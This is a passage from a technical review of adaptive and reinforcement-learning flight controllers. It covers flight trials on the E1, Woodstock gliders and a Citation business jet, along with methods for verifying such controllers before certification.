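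Two other flights came closer to a comparison between controllers. Both used a model learned earlier in the flight, but only the second added an adaptive correction for errors in that model. With the correction, the aircraft followed commands better in roll and yaw but worse in pitch. Snyder and colleagues draw no real conclusion, because each flight had produced a different model.

A simpler controller failed on a healthy E1 after learning had stopped, because it had frozen its gains at the wrong speed. It took its gains from the model and held them when the pilot handed over control. At the first handover, at the target speed of 55 knots, the roll gain was 0.06 and the aircraft flew well. A later handover took place at about half that speed, where the surfaces produce much less force, and the controller held a gain of 0.5. The automatic throttle then accelerated the aircraft to 55 knots,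 where this gain was about eight times (roughly 18 decibels above) the value that had worked. The aircraft went into an unstable roll oscillation, and the pilot took back control.

Advocates of freezing would not have approved this design, since nobody had tested the frozen value across the speed range. It still shows that freezing a learned parameter does not make it correct. The remedy was to recalculate the gain for the current flight condition, much as long-established gain schedules do.

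Both Woodstock flights ended in loss of control. Each glider started from a tethered balloon at an angle of attack well beyond 90 degrees and with almost no airspeed, so the controller's initial guess was very likely to be poor. On the first flight, the controller immediately commanded the nose up. The moving tail hit the balloon's support structure, which broke the tail's actuator linkage, and the glider spiralled inverted to the ground.

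The second glider cleared the balloon and began to raise its nose. Because the test range was small, the guidance system soon commanded a turn, apparently before the controller had learned to control the glider, which stalled into a spiral. A faulty altimeter then triggered a landing mode that kept raising the nose, although recovering from the stall required lowering it. The controller had still not established control as the glider descended.

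Snyder and colleagues conclude that Learn-to-Fly is feasible but that the present system cannot work on every aircraft. They would prefer that an aircraft not have to manoeuvre while learning, but a damaged airliner may have to.

### Reinforcement learning on a business jet

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Delft University of Technology ran the Citation trials on a crewed aircraft certified under EASA's rules for large aeroplanes. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account in *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*. They believe the trials were the first flight test of a reinforcement-learning controller that learned in flight on this class of aircraft.

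The controller started each trial with no model of the aircraft and no training. It estimated 1,000 times a second how the Citation responded to small control movements. Another program, running 20 times a second, estimated the future error in the rate of rotation plus the control effort if the controller kept flying the same way. The controller then chose the movement that would reduce this sum most.

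All five failures came in the first ten trials, when the controller learned a model, fixed it, and then flew with it. In the two failed pitch trials, the model had a wrong sign, so the controller moved the elevator the wrong way at first. All three roll trials that used this method failed. In two of them, the test movements had already taken the aircraft away from level flight. In the third, the engineers had shortened the training so much that the parameters had not settled.

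Continuous learning did better than learning and then freezing within a minute or two, and the team used it from then on. This suggests that an aircraft that has to learn after damage should keep learning rather than freeze its first solution. It is not evidence against a controller that engineers freeze on the ground after months of testing.

The pass mark was also fairly generous. Two of the passing trials had an "oscillatory response", and another was slightly oscillatory with the flaps fully extended. During continuous learning, the controller still made errors estimating the effect of the control surfaces, but it flew the aircraft anyway.

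In the last five trials, the team compared the aircraft in its normal configuration with the aircraft with its landing gear down or flaps extended. The learned parameters differed most between the normal and full-flap configurations, so the controller was responding to a real change. But the pilots changed the configuration and trimmed the aircraft before they engaged the controller. Konatala and colleagues suggest future tests that make such changes during learning and introduce engine failures or stuck control surfaces.

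No fixed controller flew the same tasks for comparison. The trials show that this controller can quickly learn to fly an ordinary aircraft, but they don't show that it would save a damaged one, because autopilots already fly aircraft with their gear and flaps down.

### Adaptation against fixed control

The table sets out the trials with a clear enough result to compare.

| Vehicle | Fault or change | Compared with | Result |
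|---|---|---|---|
| X-15-3 | Real electrical fault on its last flight | Other X-15s, which also differed in other ways | Better re-entry handling, one fatal accident in 65 flights |
| NF-15B | Stabilator held still by software | Same aircraft with adaptation off | Better in pitch, tendency to oscillate in roll |
| AirSTAR (simulator) | Reduced pitch stability | Fixed controller | Better in three degraded cases, similar when healthy |
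| Small drone | Aileron or rudder locked in place | Commercial autopilot alone | Recovered where the autopilot became unstable |
| E1 | Instability added by software | Remote pilot | Stable after early oscillations |
| Woodstock | Broken tail on one flight, faulty altimeter on the other | Nothing | Both gliders lost control |
| Citation II | Landing gear and flaps | Nothing | 16 of 21 trials met the specification |

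Adaptation outperformed the fixed controller on the drone and in the AirSTAR simulator, but results on the NF-15B were mixed. These tests are reasonable evidence that adaptation can help when a known kind of fault makes an aircraft less stable or disables one control surface. They are weaker evidence that adaptation beats a good fixed controller, because none of them included the strongest alternative, a robust controller or a set of stored gains prepared for the same fault.

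Adaptation did much worse against real faults. All three vehicles that crashed had a real fault: the electrical disturbance on the X-15-3, the broken tail on the first Woodstock and the faulty altimeter on the second. Three crashes are too few to give a failure rate, and real faults that aircraft survive get less attention. The MH-96 also kept working through electronic failures that its pilots did not notice, though this was partly due to its duplicate channels.

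The kind of fault probably matters more than the number of faults. Test teams usually simulate a well-defined change in the aircraft, such as lost stability or a locked control surface, which adaptive laws are meant to correct. The real faults corrupted electrical power or a sensor, or came from the controller's own command. Stability proofs seldom cover these kinds of faults.

Adaptation also caused trouble on healthy aircraft. All five failed Citation trials were on an undamaged jet, and the E1 that went into a roll oscillation was also healthy. On the X-15-3, excessive gain caused growing oscillations in flight. These were experimental designs, and engineers corrected several of the causes. The much simpler SLS multiplier caused no such trouble on Artemis I.

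### How much people contributed to safety

In most of these trials, someone was ready to take over. The E1's remote pilot took off and landed by hand, could switch back to direct control, and did so when the roll oscillation began. The software that made the E1 unstable was equally easy to turn off.

The Citation team had several safeguards. The experimental system moved the surfaces through the autopilot's servo motors, which connect to the ordinary control cables through clutches. The controller handled either pitch or roll in each manoeuvre, not both, at altitudes between 2,000 and 3,650 metres. A program compared the aircraft's predicted and measured motion, and engineers watched the results on a laptop so that they could intervene. The team had also tested the learning program in flight before letting it control the aircraft.

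Konatala and colleagues left the pilot out of the control loop, so their trials could not reveal the kind of interaction that had spoiled the NF-15B's roll response.

A test crew at a safe height, expecting a failure, can readily disengage a controller. Adams was in a worse position, with experiments to run, unreliable instruments and misleading reassurance from the ground, and the MH-96 stayed engaged. An airline crew flying a damaged aircraft would be in a situation more like his than the Citation crew's. A manufacturer therefore can't treat the successful trials as evidence for the adaptive controller alone. It would have to give the airliner an equally reliable way to disconnect the controller, or show that the controller didn't need one.

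### Rare events and long service

The 11 successful Citation trials in a row are encouraging, but a controller that failed in 24 per cent of trials would still produce such a run about one time in 20 (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05). That calculation treats the trials as independent samples of one system, but they were similar manoeuvres by a single aircraft in a narrow range of speeds, so they are even weaker evidence about other conditions.

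The flying time is far too short to show whether a failure meets a certification limit of less than once in a billion hours. An average X-15 flight lasted about 12 minutes after release, so the MH-96's 65 flights amount to about 13 hours. Twenty-one Citation trials of about 100 seconds each add up to 35 minutes.

Proving a benefit takes less data than proving that harm is extremely rare, but still more than anyone has. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that adaptation raises the chance of surviving severe damage from 30 to 70 per cent. A standard calculation, with a 5 per cent risk of a false positive and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, gives the number of cases needed with each controller:

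n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.3)² ≈ 21

The comparison would need 42 damaged aircraft in all. If such damage occurs once in 100 million flight hours, the worldwide fleet, flying as many hours each year as in 2025, would take more than 50 years to have that many cases. If a good fixed controller already gives a 60 per cent chance of survival, detecting an improvement to 70 per cent would take about 350 cases with each controller.

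Test teams can collect 42 cases in a few weeks by simulating the damage. They would then know a good deal about how the controller handles the faults they chose, and could measure this more precisely by repeating those faults. They would still not know how it handles torn structure, a false sensor reading or a combination of faults that nobody thought to simulate.

Short trials also miss slow failures such as parameter drift. The Citation team reset every learned parameter after each trial, so drift could not build up across trials. An airliner's controller might keep its learned parameters through thousands of flight hours, which none of these trials tested.

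## Whether adapted behaviour can be verified before flight

Flight tests cannot take an adaptive controller through every set of parameters it might learn in years of service, so the manufacturer would have to do most of the checking on the ground. These checks would need to cover the flight conditions, as for any controller, and also the parameter values the controller might hold when it meets those conditions. A method can cover the flight conditions well and the parameter values poorly, or the reverse.

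### Jacklin's gaps since 2008

In 2008, Jacklin reviewed DO-178B, the software standard then in force, for places where an adaptive controller would have trouble. Of 25 topics, only six looked harder than for ordinary software: performance requirements, software requirements, the verification plan, test cases, life-cycle data and the overall plan for certification. Ten years later, Nguyen regrouped the problems into five gaps and described them all as open.

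The first obstacle is a lack of design requirements for adaptive controllers. For a fixed controller, an engineer can require 6 decibels of gain margin and test for it. NASA proposed some measures for adaptive controllers in 2009, including stability margin and steady-state error, but in 2018 Nguyen wrote that these measures still needed to be validated in simulations and flight tests.

The second gap, in proving stability, has narrowed for small systems. The third gap is the lack of standard simulations. DO-178C allows certification credit for high-fidelity simulation, but Nguyen found no agreed benchmark. Without one, an authority can't easily compare two manufacturers' results or judge whether either simulation is good enough.

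Engineers have probably made the most progress on the fourth gap, in-flight monitoring, for which ASTM now has a standard. The fifth gap is the lack of a certification plan, and the FAA's 2024 roadmap did not provide one.

Jacklin also raised a problem with redundancy. Designers often protect against software faults by having two different programs calculate the same answer and comparing the results. But two adaptive programs may reach the same final state by different routes, so both may be working correctly even when one commands 3 degrees of aileron and the other 5. Giving them the same adaptive law and the same data would make them agree, but a mistake in the law would then affect both.

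### Simulation and the search for the worst case

Engineers using Monte Carlo simulation fly a simulated aircraft many times, randomly varying its weight, the gusts and other uncertain values. If 2 per cent of cases are unsafe, 149 runs give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, but if one case in a million is unsafe, the same chance requires about 3 million runs.

Simulation can test far more manoeuvres than flying can. Ten thousand processors, each completing one simulation per second, would finish 3 billion runs in about three and a half days. If none failed, the engineers could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in a billion of the cases they sampled from were unsafe. But this rate is per simulated manoeuvre, not per flight hour, and it holds only for the simulated aircraft and the mix of cases the engineers chose. Runs that simulate only a minute or so of flight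 also miss parameter drift that builds up over hours, unless some runs start with parameters that have already drifted.

Most runs in random sampling test easy cases, so NASA developed tools that search for hard ones. RASCLE, from the Langley Research Center, calculates which change in the uncertain values would reduce stability fastest, makes that change and repeats the process. Jacklin and colleagues describe another tool, ANCT, which can use a genetic algorithm to explore the ranges of a neural flight controller's inputs and parameters.

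A search like this is good at finding faults, but it provides only weak evidence that none exist. RASCLE can follow the slope to a moderately bad case and miss a much worse one elsewhere. *Measures and LMIs for Adaptive Control Validation* (2020) gives an example in which certain parameter combinations make the system unstable, and simulations that sample too sparsely can miss the whole unstable region.

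### Margins for a controller that keeps changing

For a fixed linear controller, engineers calculate the stability margins once for each flight condition. An adaptive controller's gains change, so Jacklin argues that the usual margins are no longer meaningful, although engineers can still calculate them for a single instant by holding the gains fixed.

A margin calculated this way can mislead even when the gains don't move. Consider a disturbance x that obeys

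x′ = −x + x³

When x is close to zero, the cube is negligible and the disturbance dies away, so a linear check shows a stable system. If a gust pushes x beyond 1, the cube dominates and x grows without limit. *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* (2026) warns of the same problem in hypersonic flight, where the aerodynamics are strongly nonlinear, and calls for extensive Monte Carlo simulation before any flight test.

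Time-delay margin is easier to measure in a nonlinear system. Engineers add an artificial delay to the simulated controls and lengthen it until the aircraft becomes unstable. The result applies only to the manoeuvre and learned state tested. In the earlier drift example, the tolerable delay fell from 1.57 seconds to 0.07 seconds within an hour, so a margin measured at the start would have been more than 20 times too large by the end. Nguyen lists two analytical alternatives, the gap metric and bounded linear stability analysis, but considers both fundamentally difficult to apply.

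Engineers can also measure a margin in flight. On the X-38, a NASA prototype for a crew return vehicle, they added small movements to the elevator and rudder at chosen frequencies and calculated the margins from the response in real time. Jacklin reports that the results agreed well with a nonlinear simulation and suggests extending the method to adaptive controllers. It would give the margin for the controller's current learned state, but only after the controller has reached that state in flight.

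### Proof over every trajectory

Mathematical proof can cover every case in a stated set, including cases that no one simulated. Wagner, Henrion and Hromčík (2020) tried this in *Measures and LMIs for Lateral F-16 MRAC Validation*, using a model of an F-16 fighter with an adaptive controller. They looked for the largest final error that any flight could produce if it started within a given range of conditions.

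There are infinitely many such flights, so they described the flights collectively, by the time spent in each region of possible states. This turns the question into a linear problem, which a computer can approximate with a finite set of averages. The result is an upper limit on the worst error. Using more averages tightens the limit but takes longer to compute.

The aircraft flew at 502 feet per second and had ten seconds to reach a bank angle of 10 degrees. It passed if, at the end of the ten seconds, the combined error in bank and sideslip was below about 3.1 degrees. The table converts the published limits to degrees.

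| Level of approximation | Fixed controller: limit on error | Computing time | Adaptive controller: limit on error | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92° | 2 s | 28° | 32 s |
| 2 | 18° | 2 s | 1.5° | 20 min |
| 3 | 2.2° | 13 s | 0.2° | 74 h |
| 4 | 0.3° | 2 min | No result | – |

At the third level, the adaptive controller took about 20,000 times as long as the fixed one. That comparison is a little unfair, because the adaptive controller had already passed at the second level. It needed 20 minutes to pass, about 90 times as long as the fixed controller's 13 seconds.

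In a second case, the controls lost 80 per cent of their effect whenever the aircraft banked beyond 18 degrees. About 2 per cent of simulated flights with the fixed controller missed the target, while the adaptive controller still tracked well. Supporters of adaptation can cite this result as evidence that it helps when controls lose effectiveness.

To make the calculation manageable, Wagner and colleagues kept only one adaptive weight, acting through the ailerons, and approximated part of the tracking error. The weight started within 0.001 of zero, although they allowed it to move as far as 80 in either direction. The result therefore covers the values the controller could learn in ten seconds from a fresh start, but not an aircraft that begins the same turn after five hours of learning. Engineers could cover far more learned states by starting the weight anywhere in its range, but the limits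 would probably be looser or take longer to calculate.

Adding weights would require much more computation. Nine states plus time make ten variables, and without shortcuts the third level of a calculation like this uses 8,008 averages. Ten more weights would raise that to 230,230. Wagner and colleagues found a shortcut that let them handle nine states, up from four in their earlier work.

Reachability analysis can handle larger systems if engineers accept a weaker guarantee. *Verification of L1 Adaptive Control using Verse Library* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2023) analysed a quadrotor drone whose mass changed rapidly within known limits. The software, Verse, treats the simulator as a black box. It runs some sample flights, estimates how quickly neighbouring flights move apart, and uses that estimate to draw a tube that should contain all other possible flights. Because the estimate comes from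 samples, the guarantee is probabilistic.

With L1 control, the drone followed its path more closely than with the fixed controller alone. It still performed reasonably well with a delay of 60 milliseconds in the controls and got gradually worse as the delay increased towards 120. Song and colleagues present this as work in progress. Position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation account for all 18 of their model's dimensions, so that count doesn't include the controller's own estimates.

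Model checking handles far larger numbers, but these are counts of the states a program can reach. A model checker explores every such state and reports any that break a rule. Jacklin puts the practical limit at about 10¹²⁰ states. Rockwell Collins used the method to verify the mode logic of a flight guidance system for business and regional jets.

Model checkers handle huge numbers of states by treating large groups of similar states together, which works much better for switches and modes than for equations full of multiplication. Ten learned parameters with 1,000 values each may therefore be hard to check, even though their 10³⁰ combinations fall well within the limit. Engineers also have to round continuous parameters to a list of allowed values. If a gain drifts upwards by 0.0001 per cycle and the model rounds it to the nearest 0.01 after each cycle, the rounded gain never moves and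 the checker finds no drift.

Better software and faster computers could well make proofs much less work to produce, and may also make them easier for an authority to accept. Jacklin worried that few engineers or officials would trust a stability proof that only specialists could follow. The method of Wagner and colleagues can also produce a Lyapunov function, and checking that a given function never increases is usually much easier than finding one. An authority could run that check with its own software. It would still have to decide whether the equations describe the real aircraft, and easier proofs don't help much with that if the aircraft has lost part of a wing.

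### Checking the network in flight

NASA's Confidence Tool checks the controller during flight rather than before it. The tool uses Bayesian statistics to estimate how uncertain a neural network's output is at each moment. A small variance means the output is probably reliable, and a large one could serve as a signal to stop learning.

NASA tested the tool on its research F-15 with a 2-degree failure of the left stabilator. In pitch, the tool showed high confidence when the control errors were small. This is encouraging, but small errors are visible without the tool. A harder test is whether confidence falls early enough to warn of errors before they happen.

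The tool also can't show whether the network has found the best solution or only a locally good one. A network can settle on weights that work in the current conditions, with little variance, but do badly when the aircraft slows for landing. Wilkinson and colleagues also list an envelope tool, which would predict regions of instability so that the controller could avoid them. Both tools would help a monitor decide when to disconnect the adaptive part, but neither would show before flight that the controller is safe.

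*Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the F-15 programme, where engineers had to deal with unpredictable control behaviour in unexpected flight and fault conditions.

### The DLR and Delft campaign

The Citation flights are the best test of how well these methods work on a real aircraft. *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes the work behind the 21 trials already covered and reports 15 more from December 2023.

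The team wrote 15 requirements and checked 11 of them, including those for following commands, tolerating errors in the aircraft model, giving similar results in similar conditions, and learning stably during longer manoeuvres. The summary of requirements contains no numerical limits and uses terms such as "acceptable" behaviour, which leaves much to the judgement of whoever reads the results.

The engineers first simulated the pitch controller at 85, 95 and 105 metres per second at an altitude of 2,000 metres. It followed commands less closely at lower speeds because it had no information about speed or altitude. They fixed this by adding a schedule that varies the weight the learning program gives to tracking errors with dynamic pressure, although the controller was supposed to make schedules unnecessary.

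The researchers then varied the settings of the learning program itself. One of these, the forgetting factor, determines how quickly the program discards old data. Its value in pitch was 0.99593, applied 1,000 times a second, which gives the program a memory of about a quarter of a second. They changed this factor by 1 per cent. Lowering it by that much shortens the memory to about 0.07 seconds. They changed two other settings by 10 per cent. Performance varied smoothly, with no sudden failures.

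In the most demanding check, a genetic algorithm adjusted eight uncertain values in the roll and yaw model, including the aircraft's inertia and the effect of the ailerons, to find the combination that made the controller perform worst. The engineers then retuned the controller for that combination. Konatala and colleagues recommend repeating both steps until the search finds no more unsatisfactory cases, then running a Monte Carlo simulation. Their results are for the search and the retuning.

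None of the eight values varied by more than about 10 per cent. A 10 per cent loss of aileron effect is a change of about 0.9 decibels, whereas a 50 per cent loss is a change of 6 decibels. The search therefore shows that the controller tolerates ordinary errors in the model of an undamaged Citation, which was the requirement, but it provides no evidence about damage.

The team planned to test the controller on the flight hardware with a simulated aircraft but could not, because the aircraft model was not available in the right form. They did check the interfaces on the real aircraft on the ground. The responses in flight later looked similar to those in simulation.

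In all, 29 of the 36 trials met the specification. The December trials matter most here, because in six of them the pilots changed the aircraft's configuration while the controller was learning:

- In one trial they lowered and raised the landing gear, and the controller passed.
- In three trials they extended the flaps to 15 degrees and retracted them, and it passed each time.
- In two trials they went on to 40 degrees of flap, and it failed both times.

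The controller had passed two roll trials, with slight oscillation, when the flaps were already at 40 degrees as it started learning, so the trouble seems to come from changing the flap setting rather than from the setting itself. The two failures were the only ones in the 26 trials the team flew from the first success with continuous learning onwards. If two failures had fallen at random among those trials, the chance of their falling on this particular pair would have been 1 in 325. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because nobody picked out the pair beforehand, but the pattern is hard to attribute to chance.

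Konatala and colleagues count the requirement to adapt to configuration changes as met, and illustrate this with one of the successful 15-degree trials. They list the two failures without explaining them, and the simulation results they present don't include a flap change during learning, although an airliner extends its flaps on every approach. If verification missed this problem on a healthy aircraft, it would be a weak basis for claims about a damaged one.

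The four requirements the team didn't check were coping with turbulence, the quality of the response (such as overshoot), fault tolerance after an engine failure, and handling qualities. An authority would want evidence on all of them. The team says its methods could extend to them. This is plausible for turbulence and overshoot, which are easy to simulate. Handling qualities are harder because the trials left pilots out of the control loop.

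### Coverage of learned states

In 2016, Wilkinson and colleagues knew of no way to measure how many of the learned states the tests had covered. Nguyen's 2018 list of gaps contains no such measure, and Konatala and colleagues report none for their 2024 campaign. The methods described above also cover learned states very unevenly.

| Method | Largest example | Flight conditions covered | Learned states covered |
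|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case search | Citation II, eight uncertain values | Healthy aircraft with modest errors in the model | Those that arose during the simulations |
| Proof over all trajectories | F-16, nine states | One speed, one command, ten seconds | One weight, starting near zero |
| Reachability from samples | Quadrotor, 18 dimensions | Changing mass, delays up to 120 ms | Those reachable during the run, with a probabilistic guarantee |
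| Model checking | About 10¹²⁰ states | Modes and switches | Only rounded values |
| Confidence Tool | Neural network on an F-15 | The current condition | The current state, in flight |

The simplest way to measure test coverage would be to divide the parameter range into cells and count how many the tests visited. If two parameters are each divided into ten intervals, there are 100 cells, and tests that visit 30 of them give 30 per cent coverage. But the controller might be able to reach all 100 cells, or only 35, in which case the tests have covered most of the reachable ones. Engineers therefore need a reachability analysis to interpret the percentage.

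They also need a reason to believe that one test represents a whole cell. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest grouping values by continuity, because neighbouring values should behave alike. The earlier loop that tolerates a delay of 1.57/k seconds with a gain of k shows how this could work. Suppose k may range from 0.5 to 2, and the aircraft must always tolerate a delay of 0.5 seconds.

The lowest tolerance is 0.785 seconds, at k = 2, which leaves 0.285 seconds to spare. The tolerance changes by at most 6.28 seconds per unit of k, so a test at one value of k also covers every value within 0.285/6.28, or about 0.045, of it. Seventeen evenly spaced tests cover the whole range. An engineer who also knows that the tolerance always falls as k rises needs only one test, at k = 2.

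This does measure coverage, and it may be practical for a controller with two or three parameters. At the same spacing, ten parameters would need 17¹⁰ tests, or about 2 trillion. For a neural network, engineers would also struggle to find a useful limit on how fast the behaviour changes as the weights change. Even complete coverage of the fixed values wouldn't show that the controller is safe while it moves between them, as the Citation's flaps suggest.

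Jacklin proposed a more modest check, testing the learning program on invented aircraft for which engineers already know the right answer. This would show whether the program learns correctly in favourable conditions, but it can't work for a network with many equally good solutions, because there is no single right answer to compare with.

### What might persuade an authority

Much recent research tries to reduce how much needs verifying. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) confines learning to training on the ground, limits the size of the learned correction and adds a filter that keeps the control surfaces within safe limits, though nobody has yet tested it on flight hardware. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) allows learning in flight but limits how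 much each command may differ from the one before. The 2026 interceptor study suggests limiting how far learning can change the gains, so that every permitted gain leaves an adequate linear margin. The controller could then go through much the same certification procedure as current controllers, although it performed less well than the unrestricted version.

Regulators have not said what evidence would be enough. The most plausible first case is a controller with two or three bounded parameters, performing a level C function. Its manufacturer could use reachability analysis to show that the aircraft stays safe from any starting value in the parameter range, not just from zero, and with the parameters changing as fast as the adaptation law allows. The analysis would have to include delay, turbulence and routine changes such as extending the flaps. The manufacturer should also publish its predictions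 before the flight tests, so that the authority could check them against the results. No one has yet produced all of this for one aircraft, but each part looks feasible for a controller with so few parameters.

Level A would require much more, because the analysis would also have to cover faulty sensors and combinations of failures at a rate of about one in a billion hours. The most convincing result would show that the aircraft remains safe even if the controller sets the worst permitted parameters at the worst moment, which would make the learning irrelevant. Authorities already know how to assess that kind of argument for a fixed controller. This would require a narrow parameter range or a very cautious baseline. A multiplier that can double the gain uses up 6 decibels of margin, so a healthy aircraft would need to start with 12 decibels to have 6 left.
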